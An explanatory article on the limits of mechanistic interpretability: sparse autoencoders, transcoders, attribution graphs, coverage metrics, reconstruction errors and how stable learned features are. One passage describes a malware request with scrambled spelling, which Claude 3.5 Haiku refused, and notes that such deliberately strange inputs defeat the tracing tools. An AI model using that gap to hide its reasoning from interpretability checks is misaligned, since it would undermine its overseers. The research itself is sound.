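# The limits of mechanistic interpretability

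## What is mechanistic interpretability trying to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding its internal parts and working out what they do. Most recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude. Anyone with a copy of such a model can read every number in it, but reading them does not reveal how the model will respond to a new prompt. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets a demanding standard for success, under which people understand a network when they can use their knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely.

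Testing from the outside has limits, because a model can reach the right answer in a way that few people would. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognise elephants by their hide more than their shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The fish classifier could pass any test that used only photographs of fishermen holding their catch.

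### How a language model works

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). It takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and special characters. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. In Pythia-70M, a small model that researchers often study, each vector has 512 numbers.

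The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from an earlier noun. MLP layers (short for "multi-layer perceptron") process each position separately, and they contain the model's neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one round of this as two additions. If x is the vector at some position, then

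m = x + attention(x and the vectors before it)

x′ = m + MLP(m)

and x′ goes on to the next round. Since each layer only adds to the vector, the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have contributed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

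A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that piece of input. Activations vary with the prompt, while the weights, or parameters, stay fixed after training.

Large models have billions or even trillions of parameters, and nobody knows how to choose good values in advance. Training therefore starts from random ones, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains. The model predicts the next word of a text, and a separate algorithm, gradient descent, then nudges every parameter so that the correct word becomes slightly more likely. In symbols, let p be the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and let the loss L be −log p, which is small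 when p is near 1. Each weight w changes by the rule

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where ∂L/∂w measures how fast the loss would rise if w rose, and η is a small step size. The model goes through this trillions of times.

The training rule doesn't specify what any neuron is for. The loss depends only on the final prediction, so any internal arrangement that improves the prediction is acceptable. Developers design the training process, but they don't plan how the resulting capabilities will work. Martin Wattenberg, a researcher at Harvard, compared this to growing tomatoes, since a gardener can water and weed a plant without knowing how it works.

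### Features, circuits and interventions

Researchers first need units in which to explain a model that nobody designed. The usual candidate is the feature, a property of the input that the model represents internally. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. In that case, the feature corresponds to a neuron. More generally, researchers treat a feature as a direction in the model's activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. The definition is not settled, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their own notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

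A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. InceptionV1 has a car detector that combines features from earlier layers, responding to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The weights connecting the window and wheel features to the car feature make up the circuit, and a researcher can read the rule for spotting a car from them.

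Observing which inputs activate a component shows only what the component correlates with. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene, which means deliberately changing the model's internals. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) give a simple example in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They found a direction in a small language model that was active on apostrophes, subtracted it from the model's activations, and compared the next-token scores with and without it. The score for "s" fell most, as one would expect if the model uses the direction to predict the "s" in "let's".

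A null result is harder to interpret. Researchers have switched off part of a model and seen other components take over its function, so the model may normally use a part even if removing it doesn't change the output.

### Why neurons turned out to be the wrong unit

Neurons would be the most convenient parts to study, because experimenters can record all of them at once and silence or stimulate any of them. But Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reports that individual neurons "do not have consistent relationships to network behavior". *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several things that seem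 unrelated are called polysemantic, and they make circuits very hard to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that very small networks do this. Take three features, A, B and C, and only two numbers in which to store them. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

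A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose that only A is present, with strength 1. The network stores (1, 0). To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's coordinates and adds the results, which gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the network recovers the input exactly. Recovery is inaccurate when several features are present at once. If A and B are both present with strength 1, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the network reads each feature at half strength. If all three are present with strength 1, their vectors cancel out and the network reads every feature as zero.

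How much that matters depends on how often it happens. If each of the three features appears independently in one input out of a hundred, about 3 inputs per hundred contain exactly one of them, and about 3 per ten thousand contain two or more. The network can therefore store a third feature with only rare errors. Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, but it stored more as the features became rarer. Larger models can store far more features this way, because a space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular.

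The triangle also shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. The first of the two stored numbers changes whenever A, B or C appears, so a researcher watching only that number would see a unit with three unrelated meanings. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition also cannot fully explain polysemantic neurons, since Bricken and colleagues found them even in networks they had trained to rule superposition out.

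### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are overlapping directions, researchers have to recover those directions from activations that mix them. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. The version Cunningham and colleagues used works as follows.

1. The researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation vectors x at one layer. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout.
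2. The SAE computes a strength for each dictionary entry, c = ReLU(Mx + b), where M and b are parameters that it learns. The list c is longer than x, and most of its numbers should be zero.
3. It rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, where each f is the direction belonging to one entry.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the SAE to make the following quantity small:

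‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, and the researchers choose α to set its weight.

The triangle shows why the penalty is needed. An SAE with the dictionary A, B and C can rebuild (1, 0) as 1 × A, as 2 × A + 1 × B + 1 × C, or in infinitely many other ways, because A, B and C add up to zero. All of these have a reconstruction error of zero, so the squared error alone can't single out the true one. The strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which has only one active entry and is the true one here. This preference reflects the researchers' assumption that few features are active at a time. The penalty also makes the SAE rebuild the activation slightly too weakly, even with a perfect dictionary. With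 α at 0.1, the lowest total comes from a strength of 0.95 instead of 1.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons. They trained on 8 billion recorded activations and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 entries. The entries have no labels, so a researcher looks at the texts that activate an entry most strongly, guesses what they have in common, and can then test the guess by intervening. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes essentially the same procedure.

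An SAE shows what an activation contains at one point in the model. It does not show how the next layer turns that content into something else. For that, Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders, which have the same structure as SAEs and a different target. A transcoder receives what goes into an MLP layer and has to reproduce what comes out:

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Here TC(x) is the transcoder's output, the z's are the strengths of its entries, and λ has the same role as α. A good transcoder can replace the layer, and the connections between its entries become easy to calculate. Within one token position, the direct effect of an earlier entry on a later one equals the earlier entry's strength on the current input, multiplied by a number that depends only on the weights and is therefore the same for every input. This let Dunefsky and colleagues learn something about an entry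 in GPT-2 small without running the model on any text. They calculated which tokens would activate the entry most, found "kowski", "owsky", "chenko" and similar endings, and concluded that it generally responds to Polish surnames.

### From *Zoom In* to attribution graphs

The programme took shape in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, in which Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models. Their evidence came from image classifiers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021) extended the approach to transformers. The work on superposition followed in 2022, and the first SAE results on language models in autumn 2023. By May 2024 Anthropic had extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet,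 a commercial model.

Identifying features did not explain how a model gets from prompt to answer. In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. The graphs are built with cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The nodes of a graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the reconstruction errors, which are whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The edges show how strongly one node increased or decreased another's value. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved.

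Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". A graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the researchers also intervened in the model itself. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the output changed to other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the output changed to "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that, for this prompt, the model forms a representation of the state and uses it to produce the capital.

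It is evidence about only one prompt, though. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats generalizing from such examples to an account of the whole model as a central unsolved problem. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes optimism about the field in 2023, confusion in 2024 and 2025, when methods that had worked on toy models disappointed on real ones, and a revival since then that no longer relies on a single technique. Neuronpedia (2026), an open-source platform for this research, now lists natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, alongside its circuit-tracing tool.

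### Parts, behaviour and training

"Explaining" the Dallas answer could mean three different things, and success at one does not bring the others with it.

One question is what parts the model has. For example, does Claude 3.5 Haiku itself contain a Texas feature, or does the feature belong to the dictionary that researchers trained to imitate the model? Reconstruction error and the texts that activate a dictionary entry are both evidence on this question.

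Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a model's parts produce its behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues stress that a complete list of features would not explain this, because one also has to know how the features interact. The swap from Texas to California tested how they interact.

Another question is how training produced the parts. Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution, since both are simple processes with intricate products. In the Dallas case, they found that the model used a shortcut to "Austin" alongside the two-step route through Texas. Interventions on the finished model can measure how much each route contributes, but they can't show why gradient descent produced both, which came first, or whether a run from different starting weights would have produced either. Evidence on those points has to come from training itself, through checkpoints (copies of the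 model saved partway through) and repeated runs with different random seeds. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, draws a similar distinction between which functions a network can represent and why gradient-based training selects one solution among the many available.

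## How much of a language model do the tools explain?

Published estimates of how much the tools explain differ widely, partly because researchers measure different things. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported a score of 98.2% for a dictionary that OpenAI had trained on GPT-4. The score measures how well GPT-4 still predicted text after the dictionary's output was substituted at one layer. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

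### Four meanings of "percentage explained"

The simplest measure is variance explained, the share of the variation in a model's activations that a dictionary rebuilds. If x is the real activation and x̂ the rebuilt one, then

variance explained = 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

where Var adds up the variances of all the coordinates. This measure ignores what the rest of the model does with the activations, so a dictionary could score well and still lose something that later layers need.

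Loss recovered is meant to catch that. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the real activations at one layer with the rebuilt ones, and see how much worse the predictions become. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, give the usual formula:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the original model's loss, L_SAE is its loss with reconstructed activations, and L_zero is its loss with every activation at that layer set to zero. A perfect dictionary scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

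Researchers can also take things the model has demonstrably learned, such as the names of London's boroughs, and count how many have their own entry in the dictionary. Or they can measure the share of prompts for which the tools give a usable explanation of the model's answer. The share of prompts is probably closest to what most people mean by explaining a model, but it is the least exact measure because someone has to judge whether each explanation is usable.

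A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a layer carries two independent features in perpendicular directions. The common one is present in half of all inputs with strength 19.9, and the rare one in 1% of inputs with strength 10.05. A feature present with probability p and strength s has variance p(1 − p)s², which is 99 for the common feature and 1 for the rare one. The rare feature is about half as strong as the common one when it appears, so its low variance is mostly due to its rarity.

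Now suppose an SAE's dictionary contains only the common feature and rebuilds it perfectly. The error is then the entire rare feature, and the dictionary explains 1 − 1/100, or 99%, of the variance. But if the model refuses to write malware only when the rare feature is present, the dictionary explains nothing about those refusals, or about any other behaviour that depends on that feature.

Loss recovered would not reveal the problem either. Suppose that on inputs with the rare feature, the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, and that this falls to 0.01 when the reconstruction removes the feature. The loss on those inputs rises by 4.5, but because they make up only 1% of all inputs, the average loss rises by 0.045. If zeroing the layer raises the average loss by 9, the dictionary recovers 99.5% of the loss. Yet it contains only one of the two concepts, so its concept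 coverage is 50%, and it gives no usable account of any prompt that involves the rare feature.

A dictionary could explain 100% of the variance in a model's activations without helping researchers understand the model's structure. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary of unlimited size could rebuild any activation with a single active entry by having an entry for every possible direction.

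### Dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three SAEs trained on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a given token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the entries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live entries.

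To look for a particular concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five dictionary entries that were most active on the last token. Claude described what each entry responded to, and a person judged whether the description was specific to the concept. In the largest dictionary, they found entries for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough when asked and could name tens of individual streets in many of them.

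Rarity accounted for much of what the dictionaries missed. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to contain a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold, slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live entries. For the largest dictionary, that threshold was somewhat less than one mention per 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with roughly a billion live entries. The researchers thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Sonnet has. They also expected that extracting the rest with their method, across all layers, would take much more computation than training Sonnet had.

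The 60% figure may understate how much information about the boroughs the SAE preserved, because a concept without its own entry can still survive in the reconstruction. For example, an entry for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. But someone studying what the model does with a borough without its own entry would have had no single entry to inspect or switch off.

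Any list of concepts that people write down is also biased, since it can only contain concepts they thought of. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real model, so counting how many of them a tool finds is possible only with artificial data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on data generated from 128 known features. An SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept the 20 most active entries on each input, and 23.4% when it kept 50. Another training method found all of them when its settings covered the frequencies at which the features occurred, and 3.9% when they didn't. The experiment gives little direct evidence about language models, but anyone who trains an SAE on a real model has to choose the same kinds of settings without knowing the right values.

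OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million entries, of which only 7% were dead. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens, using activations from about five-sixths of the way through the model. For each token, the dictionary kept a fixed number of the most active entries and set the rest to zero, so it didn't need a sparsity penalty.

The 98.2% at the start of this section is this dictionary's loss recovered, a measure that Gao and colleagues considered too generous. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything that earlier layers have contributed, which makes the model's predictions so bad that L_zero is enormous and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues proposed instead to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the SAE's reconstruction in place. The answer was 10% of the compute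 OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-4.

The same substitution recovered 98.2% of the loss but lost the benefit of nine-tenths of the training compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest rise in average loss can correspond to a large cut in compute. I think the compute figure is more informative here, because much of the difference between a strong model and a weaker one lies in that last small reduction in loss.

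Gao and colleagues also found that, within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. When they fitted a curve of error against dictionary size, the fit improved substantially if they included a constant term, which represents error that no increase in dictionary size would remove.

### What circuit tracing covered

These SAEs replaced activations at only one layer. The replacement model in circuit tracing substitutes transcoder features for the MLP neurons in every layer, so errors in early layers feed into later ones. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for the research model, with an average of 88 active features per token, and about 21.7% for Haiku, with an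 average of 235.

They then ran the research model's replacement on its own, and its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by using only prompts that the original model got right with a confidence below 80%, which excludes the many tokens that are easy to guess.

A replacement model might match many of the original model's top predictions and still miss most of what the original computes, so agreement on the most likely token is weak evidence of coverage. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to estimate which part of a model's own computational graph, at a given size, best reproduces the full model's output. In a variety of language models, a small part consisting mostly of early-layer components could reproduce the top of the output distribution.

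Attribution graphs avoid the mismatch by adding the errors back in. For each prompt, the researchers calculate the difference between each MLP layer's output and the transcoder's, and insert it as a fixed quantity. They also copy the original model's attention patterns. These steps guarantee that the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the model, however bad the transcoder is, so the match matters less than how much the corrections contribute to it. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a researcher can't trace a path back beyond them.

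Ameisen and colleagues used two scores to measure how much their graphs explain. The completeness score is the share of the input to a graph's nodes that does not come from errors, with more important nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the words of the prompt. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph for the same prompt that used a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

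Errors compound with each step back from the output, which helps explain the gap. If errors supply a fifth of the input to every node, 80% of the influence remains traceable after one step, 64% after two and 41% after four. Shorter paths lose less, which is one of the main reasons for using the cross-layer transcoder. On a prompt about capital cities, its average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders.

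Simplifying a graph so that people can read it further reduces how much of the model's computation it covers. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. For one prompt about an acronym, the graph's completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default version), and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

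On some prompts, errors dominate the graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalisation, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request as harmful. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this. This limits the method's use for studying attempts to get around a model's safeguards, since those attempts are often deliberately strange.

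This is the background to Lindsey and colleagues' figure of about a quarter, which they describe as hard to quantify. They add that even their published examples, which are successes, capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Incomplete coverage also makes failures ambiguous. They found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the rhyming poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not plan, or the transcoder may lack features for those words, and researchers cannot tell which from the graphs.

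The tools also show only active features, so they can miss explanations that depend on inactive ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when a question concerns someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan. Explaining why the model answers requires noticing that these features are inactive, but tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing Jordan with an invented name, Michael Batkin. This comparison works when researchers already suspect what they are looking for.

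### What the errors contain

Reconstruction errors would be less worrying if they were random noise. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that they were not. They took public SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and looked for a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation:

x − x̂ ≈ Bx

In the example with two features, the error is exactly the rare feature. A matrix that keeps the rare feature's direction and deletes the common one's would predict the error perfectly. So if a dictionary has failed to learn some directions, we would expect its error to be linearly predictable. In the main experiments, the best matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the errors, depending on the SAE. Larger dictionaries also tended to have larger errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

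In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, however, the nonlinear error, which no matrix could predict, stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active entries stayed the same. If that trend continues, larger dictionaries will keep capturing missing directions, but their error will never fall below a floor. This fits the constant term in Gao and colleagues' curve.

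Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the nonlinear error alone. These were less accurate and less interpretable than SAEs trained on the linear part, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features. It still affected the model's performance, since each part of the error raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size. Choosing the strengths of the dictionary entries more slowly and carefully barely reduced the nonlinear error. Predicting it from the SAE outputs of earlier parts of the model reduced it more, so at least some of it seems to have a structure that a dictionary for a single location misses.

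A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors*, looked at what errors do in one computation. The researchers, who were working on a project at AI Safety Camp, studied how Gemma 2 2B continues sentences such as "The girl that the assistants hate". The next verb has to be singular to agree with "girl", although the nearest noun is plural. They built circuits out of SAE features and error nodes and measured how much of the model's performance a circuit preserved:

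F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this formula, m is the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average value, and ∅ is the model with everything set to its average. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream did far more damage than removing those in the MLP and attention outputs.

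The averages in their results can also mislead. A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean F of 0.833 over all prompts, but the mean fell to 0.526 when the researchers kept only the prompts on which the model clearly favoured the right verb. Even the lower mean did not describe a typical prompt, because the circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

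The errors appeared to carry information about the sentence. When the researchers replaced them with the errors from a matching sentence that needed the other verb form, the model's scores shifted towards that form. The researchers suspected that the errors contained intermediate steps of the computation, which the model may spread over several layers so that no single layer's SAE captures them. A commenter suggested another possibility, that a reconstruction without its error is so unlike a normal activation that later layers malfunction. The replacement experiment suggests that this is not the full explanation, but both effects could be present, and the researchers called their results preliminary.

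If much of the linear error consists of rare concepts, training an SAE on text where those concepts are common could reduce it. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, then compared them with general-purpose SAEs of the same size from the public Gemma Scope collection. The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance, recovered more of the loss, and had entries for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis, and less of their remaining error was linear.

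This is real progress on missing directions, but it sacrifices breadth. It does little to reduce the nonlinear error, which makes up a larger share of the remaining error. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features that a domain requires. Their measurements can't establish that, because a dictionary that explains 99% of the variance on medical text could still lack the feature behind a rare and dangerous piece of advice. Researchers also have to pick the domain in advance, which is difficult when they most want to find behaviour they haven't anticipated.

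### Features that need several dimensions

An SAE gives each entry a single direction. This suits a property that can be more or less present, but it makes the months of the year hard to represent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that the language model Mistral-7B's activations on month names form a ring in calendar order. Moving an activation around the ring changed the model's predictions about months, so the ring has a causal role.

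If the ring is a circle of radius 1 and an SAE can use only one entry at a time to rebuild a point on it, the smallest possible error is sin θ, where θ is the angle between the point and the nearest entry's direction. With N evenly spaced directions, the largest such angle is 180°/N. Keeping the error below 0.1 everywhere therefore takes 32 entries, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315. A researcher inspecting those 315 narrow features one by one could easily miss that they belong to one circle.

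Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this. For a feature with d dimensions and an SAE that can devote at most k active entries to it, where k is smaller than d, the number of entries must grow at least in proportion to

(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the size of the activation and ε the error one is willing to accept. The circle has d = 2 and k = 1, so ten times the accuracy takes about ten times the entries. For a feature with five dimensions and one active entry, it would take ten thousand times as many.

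Allowing more active entries removes this obstacle. Four directions, pointing up, down, left and right, can rebuild every point on the circle exactly if two of them can be active together. But the usual sparsity penalty still favours splitting. A point halfway between up and right has coordinates of about (0.71, 0.71), so its two strengths add up to about 1.41. An extra direction pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding directions can lower the training objective in this way even when the existing ones already suffice.

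Their alternative replaces single directions with small groups of directions that switch on and off together. In Mistral-7B, the representation of months came mainly from 12 entries of an ordinary SAE, but from only two groups with the new method, one of which contained the complete ring. In tests on GPT-2 with equal budgets, the groups also made it easier to identify the members of a family of concepts from a few numbers. However, they rebuilt the activations less accurately, so a ranking based on reconstruction alone would favor the ordinary SAE, even though it splits the months across more entries.

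### Why attention reads from one word and not another

The gaps so far concern what the model represents. Attribution graphs also leave out a step of the computation itself, the choice of where attention looks. An attention layer consists of several units called heads. For a current position i and an earlier position j, each head computes a score

score = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ)

where Q and K are matrices of weights. The scores determine how much information the head copies from each earlier position. Circuit tracing holds these amounts constant, which keeps the relations between features simple enough to calculate. The intervention experiments in Ameisen and colleagues' paper hold them constant too, so they do not test how a change to a feature would have redirected attention.

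For some prompts, this removes the part worth explaining. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the output. That is less than older methods recovered, since research on much smaller models had already identified the likely mechanism, an attention head that attends to the word that came after an earlier "Aunt".

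A more troubling case is a multiple-choice question that asked when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The researchers traced the model's answer of "B". The graph showed that information had come from the tokens around option B, but not how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The researchers searched manually and found three features that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these were important. They could only conjecture how the features directed attention.

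In principle, the same features can explain the scores. If xᵢ is a sum of features fₛ with strengths aₛ, and xⱼ is a sum of features gₜ with strengths bₜ, then the score splits into a contribution from every pair:

score = Σₛ Σₜ aₛbₜ (Qfₛ) · (Kgₜ)

For "Sally", one would expect a large contribution from the pair "this word is Aunt" at the current position and "the previous word was Aunt" at the earlier one. Ameisen and colleagues suggested this approach but noted that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. With 235 active features at each position, a single head could have up to about 55,000 feature pairs for a single pair of positions. They also suspected that models spread one attentional behaviour over several heads, in which case even a complete list of pairs for one head could mislead.

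Researchers have also trained dictionaries on the outputs of attention layers, work covered in the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues. Such a dictionary describes what an attention layer contributed. It can show that a head moved "Sally" to the end of the sentence, as the attribution graph already did, but the head attended to "Sally" because of the attention scores, which the dictionary doesn't describe.

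## Are the components the tools find the model's own?

A dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly and still divide it into parts that the model doesn't use. Researchers have no list of the model's real features to check against, but they can change something unrelated to the model, such as the SAE's random seed or dictionary size, and see which entries still appear. They can also apply the tool to a model that has learned nothing and see whether the results differ.

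### Different seeds, different dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Each had about 32,000 entries and was trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Because an SAE's entries come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing between the two SAEs' entries with the highest average similarity.

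Paulo and Belrose measured the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each entry has one direction that the SAE uses to detect it and another that it adds to the reconstruction. They counted an entry as shared if both directions matched it to the same entry in the other SAE, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their entries. For a pair of SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even among nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in no other run.

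Some of the unshared entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a label describing this pattern predicted its activations well. The entry matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only that other SAE would probably never have seen the country-name entry.

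How much this matters depends on what the unstable entries do. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. They used a looser matching rule that compared only the reconstruction directions. About 52% of the entries were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. The researchers then switched off some of each kind, choosing four times as many unstable entries as stable ones because the unstable ones were active less often. Removing the unstable entries still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable entries also tended to have more superficial labels, with 39% mentioning substrings, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

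Two dictionaries can also disagree about every entry and still describe the same thing. Take a space with four dimensions. One dictionary might use the four axes, (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and another might use

(½, ½, ½, ½)  (½, ½, −½, −½)  (½, −½, ½, −½)  (½, −½, −½, ½)

The directions in either set can be combined, in positive and negative amounts, to produce every point in the space. But no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so under the 0.7 rule the two dictionaries have no entries in common. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable entries of each run were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions from one run approximated the unstable entries of another well. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay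 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while entries for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this does not prove that all instability in real models has the same cause.

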